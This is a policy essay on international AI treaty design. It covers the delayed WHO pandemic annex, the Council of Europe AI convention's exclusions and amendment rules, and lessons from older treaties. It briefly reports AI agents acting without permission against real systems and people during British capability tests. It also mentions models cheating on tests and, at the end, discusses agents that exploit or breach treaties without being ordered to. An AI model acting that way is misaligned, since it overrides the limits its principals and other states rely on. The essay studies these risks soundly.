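WHO's members decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and adopted it on 20 May 2025. They had not settled the hardest question, how countries that share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens would receive vaccines, medicines and other benefits in return. To save the rest of the text, they left that question for a later annex, as Think Global Health explained at the time.

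Drafters often leave details to a later annex, but this agreement cannot take effect without its annex. Under Article 31 (WHO, 2025), no state can sign until the World Health Assembly, WHO's annual meeting of member states, has adopted the annex. The agreement then needs sixty ratifications to take effect.

The negotiators had a year and missed the deadline of May 2026. They then planned to submit the annex in May 2027 or at an earlier special session, according to The Star's *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen-sharing dispute* (2026). When their ninth meeting opened on 2 November, African states insisted that neither access to pathogens nor the sharing of benefits could come at the expense of the other, according to Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns to Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026). The meeting's Brazilian co-chair said it brought "significant progress", Boursorama's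 *Des « progrès » en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* reports, and three more sessions are due between January and March.

The delay has kept the whole agreement out of force, including the parts that were never in dispute. Moon (2026), in *The Pandemic Agreement's Unfinished Chapter*, describes it as in "suspended animation". In the meantime, the United States has made its own deals with 24 countries in Africa and Latin America, which will share samples and data in exchange for an estimated $20 billion in health funding over five years. The annex may be worth less the longer it takes because, as Moon points out, companies and other governments might get the data from the United States without having to provide anything through WHO's system.

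The agreement has good methods for adding rules later. Three-quarters of the parties can adopt a protocol if consensus fails, and a technical annex can bind every party that does not refuse it within six months. But nobody can use these methods until the agreement is in force. If the assembly adopts the annex in May 2027 and ratification takes as long as it did for WHO's tobacco convention, which needed only forty states, the agreement will take effect in early 2029, more than seven years after the decision to negotiate.

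An AI convention could easily repeat the mistake, for instance if states adopted its general duties but could not sign it until they had agreed on an annex about testing or about poorer countries' access to AI. Drafters can avoid this by letting the main text take effect without the annex. But developing countries had a reason to tie the main text to the annex, because they would have lost much of their bargaining power if they had accepted the duty to share pathogens first. As a compromise, the convention could take effect at once, with only the duties that depend on the missing annex suspended.

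### How far AI moves in the meantime

The research group METR estimated in March 2025 that the length of software task an AI system could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, if AI systems could do one-hour tasks when a government proposed a rule, they would be able to do four-hour tasks fourteen months later, which is how soon the quickest change in the table took effect. By the time a protocol as fast as Montreal's came into force, they would be able to do tasks that take a person about two working weeks.

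AI has improved at a similar speed in government cyber tests. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that the best models completed half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. It estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could finish unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, the length would grow more than fivefold in the time between the proposal to list Novichok agents and the date the listing took effect.

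ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones. If that is right, and an American model prompted a proposal to change a treaty, Chinese developers would match that model well before even the quickest change could take effect.

But a treaty rule does not have to be rewritten every time models improve. A duty to test every model above a threshold applies to stronger models too. A compute threshold that tightens automatically each year can keep up with cheaper training without a fourteen-month procedure. But an automatic schedule does not help against a danger nobody foresaw, such as a new way for models to cheat on a test. For that, the parties need a body that can replace a test within weeks, with the new test in force at least until they next meet.

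### Why some changes were quick

The fast changes mostly took place under treaties already in force, and they had several other advantages that AI shares only in part.

When states adopted the Montreal Protocol, scientists broadly agreed on the problem, though they had not yet firmly established that CFCs caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. But everyone could measure how much of each chemical a country made. Computation can also be measured, and governments could agree fairly quickly on how to count it. They have not agreed on which tests show that a model is safe.

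CFC production was also concentrated in a few dozen companies, and the American company DuPont alone accounted for about a quarter of world output. Frontier AI is even more concentrated, so a rule that a handful of companies followed would cover most of the danger. This advantage may not last, because falling computing requirements let more developers reach the same abilities. It also depends on whether the governments concerned want limits. Concentration helped the ozone treaty because the US government wanted limits, but in the autonomous weapons talks the leading producers are blocking them.

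Compared with other things treaties regulate, AI's biggest disadvantage is its lack of substitutes. DuPont could expect to sell replacements for CFCs, and nobody had a legitimate use for Novichok agents. A company told not to train a larger model has no equally profitable substitute, and a government that fears falling behind a rival has no substitute either. A cap on training therefore resembles limits on fossil fuels more than the phase-out of CFCs. Requiring tests is easier because developers keep their products, much as shipping companies kept sailing under the security code.

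Finally, the fast procedures allow a vote, though governments seldom need one. The Montreal Protocol's parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus, and the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention did the same with Novichok agents. But a government that knows it can be outvoted has a reason to bargain for a longer timetable or help with costs, whereas Russia in Geneva needed only to keep refusing. A voting rule is the one condition that drafters of an AI treaty can create themselves, and they have to do so before the treaty opens for signature. The United States and China have less to lose from a vote on test methods or reporting forms than from one on a training cap, so drafters could allow votes on methods and forms from the start but require both governments' consent to change the cap.

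## What the Council of Europe's AI convention leaves out

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding AI treaty, gives its parties no fast vote of this kind. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Its negotiators relied on principles broad enough to need little updating and left the most disputed subjects wholly or partly out of the text.

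The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduce the convention in full. Parties to the convention must ensure that people design, use and retire AI systems in ways "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". They must protect privacy and equality, set up independent oversight, and give people a way to complain when a system has violated their rights. Under Article 16 they must manage the risks of AI, which includes requiring tests before a system's first use, but only "where appropriate". Each party must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could meet this duty by considering a ban and deciding against it.

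### Article 3, clause by clause

Article 3 sets out which activities these duties cover. If a company sells a face-recognition system to several kinds of customer, a government's duties regarding the system depend on who is using it.

| Who uses the system | Clause | What the government must do |
|---|---|---|
| The police, or a contractor working for them | 3(1)(a) | Apply the convention |
| A supermarket chain | 3(1)(b) | Address the risks, by a method that it chooses and declares |
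| An intelligence service protecting national security | 3(2) | Nothing under the convention, on the "understanding" that the service respects international law and democratic institutions |
| The developer's engineers, before release | 3(3) | Nothing, unless their tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| The army, for national defence | 3(4) | Nothing |

#### Private companies

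For private companies, such as a supermarket, a government can either apply the convention's main duties (Chapters II to VI) or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change the declaration at any time. Either way, it must act in line with the convention's object and purpose and may not cut back its existing human rights obligations.

"Other appropriate measures" need not include new legislation and can be voluntary, according to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty. A government could therefore declare that a code of conduct written by its companies is enough. Another party might object that the code does not serve the convention's purpose and that the explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation. But Article 29 leaves disputes to negotiation or another peaceful method that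 both sides accept, so neither could force the other into court.

#### National security and defence

A party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. The clause lacks the usual phrase "which it considers necessary", so it does not explicitly let each party judge for itself which activities qualify. Another party could argue, for instance, that software for tracking journalists has nothing to do with national security. But without a court to settle the dispute, the government that runs the software will usually decide whether the exemption applies.

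The exclusion comes with an "understanding" that the excluded activities comply with international law. This can be read in two ways. A critic could argue that surveillance violating human rights falls outside the exclusion, so the whole convention applies to it. A government would answer that an understanding is an expectation, not a condition. On either reading, the clause sets no standard of conduct beyond what international law already required.

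ECNL (2023), a European civil society group, argued during the negotiations for something closer to an exception. It pointed out that the main UN human rights treaties let states restrict rights for national security, but only if the restriction has a clear basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. Under that model, an intelligence service would have to justify its system, whereas under Article 3(2) it only has to show that the system concerns national security. People in the Council's 46 member states can still complain to the European Court of Human Rights, because Article 21 preserves existing rights, but people in the United States or Japan have no such court.

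The convention excludes national defence without conditions, so a government with a borderline case, such as a military intelligence programme, has an incentive to classify it as defence.

#### Research and development

The research exclusion matters most for frontier models because it covers systems "not yet made available for use", and outside testing would be most useful before release. The convention also does not define "made available", so a company that used a powerful model only internally could argue that the model was still in development.

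The convention still covers tests that could interfere with human rights, and some recent tests might qualify. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* recounts that in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers published accounts of AI agents acting without permission against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs.

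If Britain were a party, it would probably have to apply the convention to the institute's tests, since the institute is a public body, unless Britain classed the work as national security. If a private company ran the same test, Britain would only have to "address" the risk. Parties should also exchange information about risks that arise in research, but only "as appropriate".

### How the exclusions came about

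The first drafts covered both public and private actors, sorted AI systems by level of risk, and gave the people affected specific rights, such as human review of a decision. By July 2023 the negotiators had dropped all of this. They met in private, so *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute, reconstructs the talks partly from seven interviews.

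The United States made clear from the beginning that it could accept binding rules only for government use of AI, including use by contractors working for public agencies. Congress had passed no general AI law, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. American negotiators therefore proposed an opt-in, under which the convention would cover companies only if a state chose to include them. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed the proposal.

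The EU wanted an opt-out, under which the convention would cover companies unless a state exempted them. The European Commission, which negotiated for all 27 EU countries, argued that AI threatens people's rights whoever uses it. An opt-out would also have matched the EU's AI Act, which applies to both companies and public bodies, but the United States might have left the negotiations over it.

Under the compromise, each state chooses how to deal with companies but must tell the others its choice. Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in prevailed. The final text is somewhat stronger than a pure opt-in, under which a state that did nothing would have had no duties regarding companies. It is still much weaker than an opt-out, which would have applied the convention's own duties to companies by default.

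The United States and the European Commission reversed roles on national security. American officials wanted the convention to cover it, partly because that would make it hard for governments that abuse human rights, such as China's, to join a treaty that might become a global standard. The Commission had no mandate to agree. EU governments had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act, because the EU's founding treaties leave it to each member state. The United States eventually gave way.

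The United States and the EU each got the exclusion that its own law seemed to require. Private and secret uses of AI were excluded because Congress and the EU's member states would not let their negotiators promise more between 2022 and 2024, not because anyone judged those uses less dangerous than others.

The United States and the EU could both claim success. American officials got rules for government use of AI that democracies could share, which the officials saw as useful in the rivalry with China. They could also sign without the embarrassment of openly exempting companies from a human rights treaty. The EU got its approach of matching duties to risks into an international text that still addressed companies. Civil society groups, which governments kept out of the drafting sessions, won the wording about international law in the national security clause and a duty to assess the impact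 of AI on human rights.

Private companies had little reason to worry about the treaty, since American companies expected no new rules from it and companies in the EU would have to follow the AI Act anyway. According to Hoxtell, company representatives mostly stopped coming to the plenary meetings after the July 2023 draft.

### What the convention provides for later change

The convention has no annexes, thresholds or voting procedure for technical rules. Any party can propose an amendment, as can the conference of the parties or the Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council of Europe's member states. The committee has to approve the text, and the amendment takes effect thirty days after every party has accepted it.

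An amendment to the convention takes effect only if every party accepts it. This is stricter than the default in the law of treaties, where an amendment binds the states that accept it. If the convention had 30 parties and 29 of them accepted a new testing duty, the duty would not apply even among those 29. A single party could therefore keep the convention's exclusions in place indefinitely.

A protocol would avoid this problem, because each state decides for itself whether to accept it. The convention has no article on protocols, but its preamble mentions possible "further instruments to address specific issues". An early draft had mentioned "further binding or non-binding instruments" for specific sectors. The final wording covers a broader range of subjects but doesn't mention whether the instruments could be binding. The Council of Europe has added protocols to its conventions on human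 rights and data protection. A protocol on frontier models could define its own scope, which might include private developers and models still in training.

Governments would have to start work on future safety rules themselves. The conference of the parties may consider additions and amendments, but the convention gives it no power to adopt them. ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* points out that the conference also has no regular timetable. The Council's Secretary General calls it together "whenever necessary", or when a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers asks.

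The conference can also recommend how to interpret the convention, which is probably the quickest way to update it. For example, it could recommend that governments treat testing as "appropriate" for every frontier model. No government would have to follow that advice, but each has to report, within two years of becoming a party and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the convention. The conference decides what the reports should contain, so it could ask every government about frontier testing. The reports cover public authorities and private companies, but not national security or defence.

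The Council has also published HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing the impact of AI systems, which any state can use without signing the convention. Thirty countries took part in a HUDERIA training session in June 2025. Because the method is not binding, the Council can revise it without states having to ratify the changes, but governments may also apply it unevenly.

A state can also change its own duties without asking the others, by amending its declaration about companies. A government that began with voluntary measures could later apply the full duties to companies, or do the reverse. The EU has declared that it will carry out the duties for companies through the AI Act, so if it strengthens or weakens that law, its treatment of companies under the convention changes too, without a vote by the other parties. They could complain only if the result no longer matched the convention's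 purpose.

Leaving takes little more than three months' notice, which is short for a treaty.

### Who has joined

By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, and only the EU had ratified. The European Parliament had approved ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. The convention needs four more ratifications to enter into force, which cannot happen before February 2027.

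Three of the five ratifications needed for the convention to take effect must come from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, and none of its 27 countries has signed in its own name. For now, whether the convention takes effect therefore depends on the 15 non-EU members that have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine, San Marino and Andorra.

The other five signatories are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Six more non-members took part in the talks, according to the Council of Europe, but have not signed: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru. China, India and Russia did not take part, and neither did any African state.

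Countries that were not in the talks cannot join yet. Under Article 31, the Committee of Ministers can invite them only after the convention enters into force, which requires at least five ratifications, and only if every party agrees. These rules would apply to Brazil, Ghana and South Korea, which are among the countries that have shown interest in following the Council's work on AI.

### Whether the exclusions were worth it

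Hoxtell argues that the convention can cover new kinds of AI without amendment because its principles do not depend on any particular technology, much as the Council's 2001 convention on cybercrime has stayed useful for decades. But he expects the exemptions for most private activity and for national security to weaken it, because they leave gaps where AI can do the most damage to people's rights. PACE, the Council's parliamentary assembly, warmly welcomed the draft but noted that it had always wanted the treaty to cover private actors.

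The convention also never mentions general-purpose models. It requires governments to consider a system's "context and intended use" when managing risks, but a general-purpose model has no single use. A government could still treat a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon as a threat to the right to life, but the convention does not require it to look for that ability. National rules often have a similar gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers twenty jurisdictions, where three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI.

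Defenders reply that a stricter treaty would have had fewer members. Germany, France, several other EU countries and the Commission thought wide participation mattered more than an ambitious text. They gave up little at home, because the AI Act would bind them anyway. An analysis from the Lowy Institute describes the convention's standards as low but valuable as a basic minimum. Article 22 also lets every party protect people more than the convention requires.

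The record so far only weakly supports the first part of this reply. Negotiators softened the rules on companies largely to keep the United States, which signed on the first day but has not ratified. One of Hoxtell's interviewees, a government participant in the talks, thought the United States was highly unlikely to ratify under President Trump. Canada, Japan and Britain, which supported the opt-in, have not ratified either. The concession has brought in signatures, which by themselves commit a state to very little.

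However, it is too early to call this a failure. The cybercrime convention also needed five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, and it entered into force two years and seven months after opening for signature. The AI convention will not have been open that long until April 2027. The United States took almost five years to ratify the cybercrime convention, so a later president might ratify the AI convention.

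The two conventions are less alike in what members get for joining. The cybercrime convention gives police a way to obtain evidence from abroad as soon as their state joins. The AI convention's benefits are mostly reputational, and a state gets many of them just by signing. Portfolio reports that the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls it "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty that is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal. Some governments may even prefer that it stay out of force, so that the conference of the parties cannot develop shared expectations that limit their choices.

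The declarations made so far do not show whether states will use the option for companies to avoid regulating them. Only three signatories have declared how they will treat companies. The EU and Norway will apply the full duties to them, and Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures" without listing any. None of the governments that pushed for the option has declared how it would use it, and none has to until it ratifies. If they all chose voluntary codes, the clause would let the countries with the most important AI companies outside China avoid regulating them.

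Article 22 leaves governments free to go further than the convention, but few have done so for frontier models. In the twenty jurisdictions, only 22 percent of the relevant provisions are binding law, and outside the EU no government legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. The sample includes countries that never signed the convention and excludes the United States, so it cannot show what the treaty changed. Article 22 also does not release governments from their other treaties. Canada, Japan and Britain belong to the CPTPP, so a law that made access to source code a condition of selling a model could satisfy the AI convention and still break their trade commitments.

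Negotiators could have made each government's declaration about companies expire after, say, five years. A government that wanted to keep relying on voluntary measures would then have had to say so again and report what those measures had achieved. The same members, including the United States, could still have signed, because each would have kept the choice. A UN convention of the kind Singapore has proposed would need such a clause even more, because it would also have to accommodate China and Russia.

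## What older treaties show about exclusions

The Council of Europe's AI convention is too new to show whether governments will misuse its exclusions. Governments have had decades to use, and sometimes abuse, four older provisions: a permit for scientific whaling, an exemption for a pesticide, an exclusion for police chemicals and a security exception in trade law. Some are technically exceptions rather than exclusions, but all four raise the same problem of how to stop a government from using a permission to do what the treaty was made to prevent.

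### Whaling for science

Under the whaling convention of 1946, member governments set limits on how many whales their fleets may catch. In 1982 they set the limit for commercial whaling at zero, starting in the 1985–86 season. Article VIII lets any government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", on whatever conditions it "thinks fit", and exempts that killing from every other rule in the convention. The government has to report each permit, and a scientific committee may comment on the plans, but nobody else has to approve the permit.

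Japan killed only 840 whales under Article VIII research permits in the 31 years before the ban, according to WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures*. It objected to the ban, withdrew its objection in 1986 and then began a research programme in the Antarctic. The International Whaling Commission's *Total Catches* lists about 18,560 whales killed under research permits between 1986 and 2019, about 17,640 of them by Japan. Japan's average research catch rose from 27 whales a year to about 550, although the text of Article VIII had not changed.

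Australia sued Japan over its whaling in 2010. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice left Japan free to set the conditions of its permits but held that whether a hunt is for scientific research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". The court asked only whether the programme's design and scale were reasonable for Japan's stated objectives. It declined to define scientific research or to judge whether Japan's questions were worth asking.

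Japan failed this test. Its plan called for killing about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year. Whalers took 853 minke whales in the first season but only 103 in 2012–13, and they never took a humpback. Japan kept the same targets throughout, yet maintained that the smaller catches also gave useful results. The court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether methods such as tagging and tissue sampling could replace some of the killing. Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales under the programme but could cite only two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which dealt with the programme's objectives.

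The court voted twelve to four to order Japan to revoke the permits. It also found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had properly submitted its plans for review. The case took almost four years, during which Japanese ships killed another 794 whales in the Antarctic.

Japan stayed out of the Antarctic for one season, then took 335 minke whales there in 2015–16 under a new programme. The Fisheries Agency of Japan's *The Judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in the case* defended the programme on the ground that the court had not rejected lethal methods as such. Expert reviewers concluded that the new proposal did not demonstrate a need to kill whales, according to Legal Planet's *Japan Removes Whaling from ICJ Jurisdiction* (2015). Australia could not easily sue again because Japan had excluded any dispute about "living resources of the sea" from the court's jurisdiction,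 in a declaration published by the International Court of Justice (2015).

The whaling commission later declared that research hunts would need its approval, but it cannot enforce this (The Maritime Executive, *Whaling Commission Wants Control of Scientific Permits*). In 2019 Japan left the convention, stopped whaling in the Antarctic and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Its total catch fell from 640 whales in the 2018 seasons to 270 in 2022.

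In *Agriculture, Fisheries and Forest* (2018), Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argued that the other members had broken a bargain. They had agreed to reconsider the ban by 1990 and, in Japan's view, never properly did. That complaint does not make the research genuine, but it helps explain why a government that rejected the main rule relied so heavily on the exclusion.

### A pesticide exemption that shrank

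The Montreal Protocol's phase-out of methyl bromide took effect in 2005 for richer countries and in 2015 for developing ones. Farmers without a workable substitute could still get some under the exemption for critical uses. Their government had to apply for each use and each year. A committee of technical experts from several countries reviewed the application, and the parties then voted on how many tonnes to allow.

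The committee checked whether a feasible alternative existed, whether existing stocks could meet the need, and whether the country was working on a replacement. It could recommend a smaller exemption than the government requested. Governments that received an exemption had to report how much they used and submit a plan for ending the use. The totals below add up the tonnages that the parties approved, as listed in *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), a report by the Protocol's technology and economics panel (TEAP).

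| Year | Tonnes approved | Year | Tonnes approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | 2015 | 745 |
| 2006 | 13,418 | 2016 | 658 |
| 2007 | 9,161 | 2017 | 290 |
| 2008 | 6,990 | 2018 | 245 |
| 2009 | 5,255 | 2019 | 117 |
| 2010 | 3,867 | 2020 | 89 |
| 2011 | 2,343 | 2021 | 70 |
| 2012 | 1,261 | 2022 | 44 |
| 2013 | 611 | 2023 | 53 |
| 2014 | 484 | 2024 | 3.9 |

The total rose in 2015 because the ban began to cover developing countries, whose exemptions were then counted too. The United States received exemptions for 9,553 tonnes for 2005 and has received none since 2016. Only Canada applied for 2025, requesting 2.85 tonnes to treat a strawberry nursery. The parties' decision, published by UNEP, permitted the use and noted Canada's commitment not to apply for 2026.

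The reviewers were generous at first. The parties approved 86 percent of the amount governments requested for 2005. American companies held 12,994 tonnes in stock in 2004, more than the American exemption for the following year. Only countries that apply for an exemption have to report their stocks. The technical committee thinks unreported stocks may come to about 1,000 tonnes, some 260 times the amount the parties approved for 2024.

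The same treaty has a much looser exemption for quarantine and pre-shipment uses of the same chemical, methyl bromide. It lets exporters fumigate cargo to kill pests. Each government decides which uses qualify, and the parties set no tonnage limit or end date. These uses still take several thousand tonnes a year, now far more than the critical uses that the parties vote on.

### Chemicals for the police

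The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals unless a party intends them for a permitted purpose and keeps only types and quantities that fit that purpose. "Law enforcement including domestic riot control" is one of those purposes. Negotiators wanted police forces to be able to keep tear gas, but they did not define law enforcement or limit the exception to tear gas. A government must declare which riot control agents it holds, but not how much of each. It does not have to declare other chemicals it keeps for the police unless they are on the convention's lists.

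In October 2002 gunmen held more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in an aerosol that made people unconscious and killed about 130 of the hostages. British scientists later found traces of two chemicals related to the opioid fentanyl in samples from survivors. Russia treated the operation as law enforcement. Other governments worried that a state could develop such chemicals for its police and then have them ready for war.

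The parties took nineteen years to respond. In December 2021 they adopted, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, an understanding that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement. They interpreted the existing text instead of amending it formally because Russia, which voted against the understanding, could have blocked an amendment. The understanding does not cover other ways of delivering the chemicals, such as darts, and the governments that opposed it can argue that it does not bind them.

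In November 2024 the organisation that runs the Chemical Weapons Convention confirmed that samples from a Ukrainian trench contained CS, a tear gas commonly used by police that the convention forbids as a method of warfare. It did not say which side had used the gas. Because police may lawfully hold CS, an inspector who finds a stock of it before a war has no breach to report.

### Security exceptions in trade law

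Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the 1947 treaty that the WTO took over, lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The article limits this to a short list of situations, including war "or other emergency in international relations". For decades governments disagreed about whether anyone could review a government's claim to this exception, and they seldom sought a ruling. In 1975, Sweden invoked the article to restrict shoe imports, arguing that it needed a domestic shoe industry in case of war.

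The first ruling came in April 2019, in a dispute called Russia–Traffic in Transit. Russia had restricted the passage of Ukrainian goods to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and argued that a WTO panel had no power to examine its reasons. The United States, which was not a party to the dispute, also argued that panels could not review security claims. The panel disagreed and held that a panel can decide for itself whether a war or emergency exists. A government may define its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and its measure must have a plausible connection to those interests. Russia still won the case, because its relations with Ukraine had plainly been an emergency since 2014.

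The United States fared worse in December 2022, when panels ruled for China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey against its tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium. It had imposed the tariffs in 2018 in the name of national security, and they applied to allies as well as rivals. The panels found that none of the tensions the United States described amounted to a war or a comparable emergency. The United States replied that the WTO had no authority to review its security decisions. It appealed to the Appellate Body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019, so the rulings never became binding. The United States raised both tariffs to 50 percent in 2025.

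### What kept an exclusion narrow

The table compares the four provisions and adds the quarantine exemption for methyl bromide.

| Provision | Who decides | Limit on amount or time | Duty to report and justify | Outside review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific whaling | The government that issues the permit | None | Reports permits and submits plans | Experts may comment; a court, until Japan withdrew | About 18,560 whales killed |
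| Critical uses of methyl bromide | All the parties, by vote | A tonnage for one year | Full justification and yearly accounts | Technical committee | From 16,050 tonnes to 3.9 |
| Quarantine uses of methyl bromide | Each government | None | Reports quantities | None | Still thousands of tonnes a year |
| Police chemicals | Each government | Only that quantities must fit the purpose | Names of riot control agents | The other parties can vote on the meaning | Narrowed once, after 19 years |
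| Trade security exception | Each government, in listed situations | None | Plausible explanation, if another state complains | WTO panels, but a state can block the result | One defence upheld, four rejected and ignored |

The critical-use exemption is the only one here that the parties had to approve in advance, with a fixed amount and an end date, and the only one that nearly disappeared. A government that wanted to keep it had to justify it again every year. Japan never had to do this for its whaling. Instead, Australia had to bring a case against Japan and prove it.

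Reporting had the least effect on its own, because a duty to report needs someone who can act on the reports. Japan reported its permits for three decades, which gave its critics facts but no power to act on them. Helfer cites similar research on emergencies declared under human rights treaties. Governments that face strong courts and voters at home tend to tell other states which rights they are suspending and for how long, while other governments often prolong emergencies for years without explanation.

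Outside review had more effect, but it was slow and governments could escape it. Ukraine waited more than two and a half years for a ruling, and China waited more than four and a half. Japan lost one case and then withdrew from the court's jurisdiction over the subject. The United States lost four cases and appealed to a body that could not hear the appeals.

This account does not fit all the evidence, because methyl bromide use also shrank because farmers had substitutes and received money to adopt them. The technology and economics panel reports that developing countries had replaced 91.5 percent of their controlled uses by the 2015 deadline, largely through investment projects. The quarantine exemption may have lasted partly because some importing countries insist on methyl bromide. An exemption from a limit on training AI models might well turn out more like the whaling exemption than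 the methyl bromide one, because AI developers lack substitutes.

Weak exclusions can also go largely unused for a long time. The police exclusion fails nearly every test in the table, yet most police forces have kept to tear gas. Governments rarely invoked the trade security exception before 2018, probably because each feared that others would copy it. Article VIII did little harm for forty years, until the ban on commercial whaling gave Japan a reason to use it. An exclusion in an AI agreement could look just as harmless while the limits are too high to affect anyone, but governments would have a reason to use it once a limit first stopped a company's next model.

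A narrow exclusion also achieves little if a government has an easier way to avoid the rule. Norway objected to the whaling ban and never withdrew its objection, so the ban does not bind it. Since resuming commercial whaling in 1993, Norway has killed about 15,400 minke whales, nearly as many as Japan killed for research, without needing the research exclusion in Article VIII.

### Rewriting a one-sentence exclusion

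Suppose a draft AI agreement limits training runs, requires inspections of the largest data centres and promises members access to one another's models. Near the end, it includes the sentence "Nothing in this agreement prevents a party from adopting measures for AI safety."

A government could use the sentence to escape each of those three commitments. It could train a model with ten times the permitted computation and call the work research into how dangerous models behave. It could turn inspectors away on the grounds that each visit makes the model's weights easier to steal. In a trade dispute, it could cut a partner off from its models and cite an unspecified fault in the models' safeguards. Some governments would even believe their own explanations, since safety researchers do study dangerous models and thieves do target weights. If the partner complained, a tribunal would have only the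 words "for AI safety" to judge by.

The drafters can fix the sentence in five steps. Each prevents a misuse but also burdens a government acting in good faith in a real emergency.

The clause could let a party adopt its own measures only if they are "stricter than this agreement requires" and state that doing so does not release the party from its duties to limit training, test models, report incidents or admit inspectors. That would end the first two misuses and still protect the kind of national rules that source-code clauses put at risk. The drawback would be most serious in a rare case. For example, if a malicious AI program were spreading through hospital networks and the best defence were a new model that would exceed the training limit, the government would have to break the agreement or wait.

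A treaty could require a party that withholds promised access to name the risk in writing within fourteen days and to keep its measure reasonable in relation to that risk. The reasonableness test comes from the whaling case, which lets a government choose its own aims and methods but not be the judge of whether those methods are reasonable. Explaining the risk might force an honest government to describe a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, or to reveal how its intelligence service learned of it. Drafters can reduce this problem by letting the government give the sensitive details only to a few cleared experts. The government might also be unable to explain the danger fully within two weeks, so the test should depend on the evidence it had when it acted.

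A measure that withholds access could lapse after 90 days unless a majority of the parties extends it. An identical measure adopted the next day would count as the same measure. Rules that a government applies in its own market, equally to local and foreign developers, would need no end date. The drawback is that a supplier facing a lasting danger would have to win a vote among countries that want their access back.

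Drafters could provide for a review that no party can avoid. Any party could ask a standing panel of experts to rule on a measure within 30 days, and the measure would stay in force in the meantime. Japan's experience suggests that a party should not be able to withdraw from the panel's jurisdiction without leaving the whole agreement. Rulings would be final, to prevent an appeal like the American one. If the measure failed, the partner could withhold something of equal value. A government acting in good faith might lose because its officials decided in a hurry, so drafters could spare it any penalty for the period before the ruling.

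An AI agreement should include a small emergency allowance, to restore some of the flexibility that the ban on looser rules takes away. Advance approval worked well for methyl bromide, but it is too slow for a crisis. According to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, each round of applications in the United States took up to three years. In 1997, the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted a separate rule for emergencies. A government may use up to 20 tonnes without prior approval if it notifies the secretariat, and the parties review the use afterwards. An AI agreement could similarly allow one training run above the limit, up to a fixed multiple of it, with inspectors present.

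The whaling convention suggests that the allowance should also ban companies from selling emergency models afterwards. The convention let Japan sell the meat from its research, and the court found that funding considerations had played a role in the programme's design. If companies could sell emergency models, governments would be tempted to declare many more emergencies. A ban would remove that temptation, but the state would then have to pay for the defence. The fixed multiple could also be too small for the danger.

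With these changes, the clause might read:

1. A party may adopt measures to reduce risks from AI that are stricter than this agreement requires. This does not release it from any duty to limit training, test models, report incidents or admit inspectors.
2. A party that withholds access which this agreement promises shall notify the others within three days and state the risk in writing within fourteen. The measure must be reasonable in relation to that risk, on the evidence available when the party acted. It ends after 90 days unless a majority of the parties extends it.
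3. In an emergency, a party may carry out one training run in any two years at up to three times the limit, after notifying the others and with inspectors present. Nobody may sell the resulting model or access to it.
4. Any party may ask the expert panel to review a measure under this article. The panel shall decide within 30 days, its decision is final, and the measure stays in force until then.

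An importing government that discovered a dangerous model on a Monday could ban it that afternoon under paragraph 1, without notice or a time limit. A supplier could cut off access just as quickly and would owe its partners a notice by Thursday. Only the emergency training run would be delayed, because inspectors have to arrive first. Drafters could shorten that delay by stationing inspectors permanently at the largest data centres.

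The numbers in the draft are guesses, and negotiators would fight over all of them. A powerful government might also reject a review it cannot block. In that case, the drafters should keep paragraph 1 and the end date, since neither relies on a tribunal and a partner can see for itself that 90 days have passed.

### AI agents that look for loopholes

Governments will increasingly have AI agents act for them under these agreements, and the agents could make remaining loopholes easier to use. Maas and colleagues, in *Treaty-Following AI*, worry about agents that are loyal to their government but indifferent to its legal commitments. Such an agent might exploit a gap in a treaty, or simply breach it, without being ordered to, because it judged that this would help its government. Other states could not tell whether an official had ordered the action, so they might assume that one had. Even a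 government that meant to keep its promises would then struggle to convince its partners of that.
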